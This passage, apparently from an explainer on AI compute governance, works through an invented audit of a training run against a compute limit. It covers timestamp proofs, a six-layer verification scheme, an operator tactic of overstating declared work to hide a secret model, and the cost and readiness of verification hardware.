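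Such a proof weakens as the audit gets later, so it could clear an honest operator with the faster chip only if the auditor arrived by 2 July. On that date, an 11-day chain would prove that 1.1 days had passed, just enough to cover the one day since the limit took effect.

| Evidence | Slower chip (3.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | Faster chip (7.8 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored logs, sound hardware | Legal, whenever it ended | Legal, because it ended in time |
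| Anchored logs, stolen key | Legal if tests confirm the chip's speed, but later work is unverified | Legal because it ended in time, but later work is unverified |
| VDF chain only, machine ten times faster | Legal if the training transcript is genuine | Undecided |

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues designed their 2025 scheme for work on about this scale, with thousands of chips running for several months. The verifier has to answer four questions. Did the operator do the declared work? Did that work follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Are there undeclared chips? The scheme has six largely independent layers, each intended to answer all four.

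| Layer | What it could add to this audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code and data that each chip used | A rival may have designed the chips, and flaws in finished hardware are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchanged | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors and repeated computing | Power readings, and a check that the declared work explains them | The margin of error can hide small runs |
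| Whistleblower programmes | A report from an engineer that training continued after 21 June | The operator may need only a few loyal accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | Conflicting accounts of when the run ended | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or informants' reports | Other countries can't easily check it |

The invented audit relies mainly on three of its six checks: the chips' signatures, the power readings and the repeated segments. A stolen key damages the signatures but leaves the other five checks intact. However, an operator who wants to cheat will exploit whatever the verifier is worst at checking, so six good checks on the declared run are of little use if nobody can find undeclared chips.

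Employees could answer some questions that the file leaves open. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, a company would regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier, where they would compare the company's declarations with what they knew. All visits would last equally long, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the time spent there. An engineer who didn't know about a violation might still remember working on the run on 25 June. Baker and colleagues warn that this evidence will weaken as AI systems take over engineering work and fewer people are involved.

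Dates play a small part in the scheme. Baker and colleagues list 14 tests for exposing false accounts of a workload. One is to show that results appeared at certain times or in a certain order, and they mention VDFs only as a possible aid. Timestamps would add to the scheme because, under a limit that starts on 1 July, the date of the computing matters as much as the total.

### Overstating the declared work

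Baker and colleagues also describe an attack in which the operator overstates how much computing its declared work needed. Suppose the run on the slower chip took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the operator declares 3.1 × 10^25 and uses the extra 10^25 FLOP, or 6.9 million chip-hours, to train a secret model. The declared total still matches the chip-hours, and every timestamp in the file can be genuine.

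The operator could overstate the work in three ways:

- It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did. The verifier can look for duplicates and require the operator to reuse earlier results.
- It could submit a program with unnecessary calculations that it never carried out. The verifier can search the code for them, and check whether the model performs as well as its declared computing would suggest. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest version to stop.
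- It could claim to have used a large model to produce answers that a smaller calculation could predict. The verifier can ask for the large model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

An operator close to the limit has less room for this trick, because the false operations count towards its declared total.

### Readiness and cost

The case with sound hardware depends on equipment that verifiers don't yet have. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower and interview programmes could start with little preparation, but they expect operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems include checking whether network traffic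 matches a declared workload, detecting code designed to defeat checks that rerun a calculation, and building tamper-proof server enclosures.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027. In October 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reported that there was still no tamper-resistant way to read a chip's own measurements and no attested monitoring firmware. An operator could anchor its logs today, but a cautious verifier would have to assume that someone had stolen the chips' keys.

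Replacing insecure chips would be the most expensive solution. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the audit's 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. Adding sensors or network taps to existing chips should be much cheaper, though precise measurements might require one device per chip. One sensor per server rack would cost less but make it easier to hide work.

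Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For this cluster, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million. Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra 1–2% would usually be acceptable, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. Owners might tolerate these costs, but the actual cost could be higher.

Research funding has been small by comparison. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s. They expected another $2–10 million for hardware-based mechanisms after funders announced new programmes in 2025.
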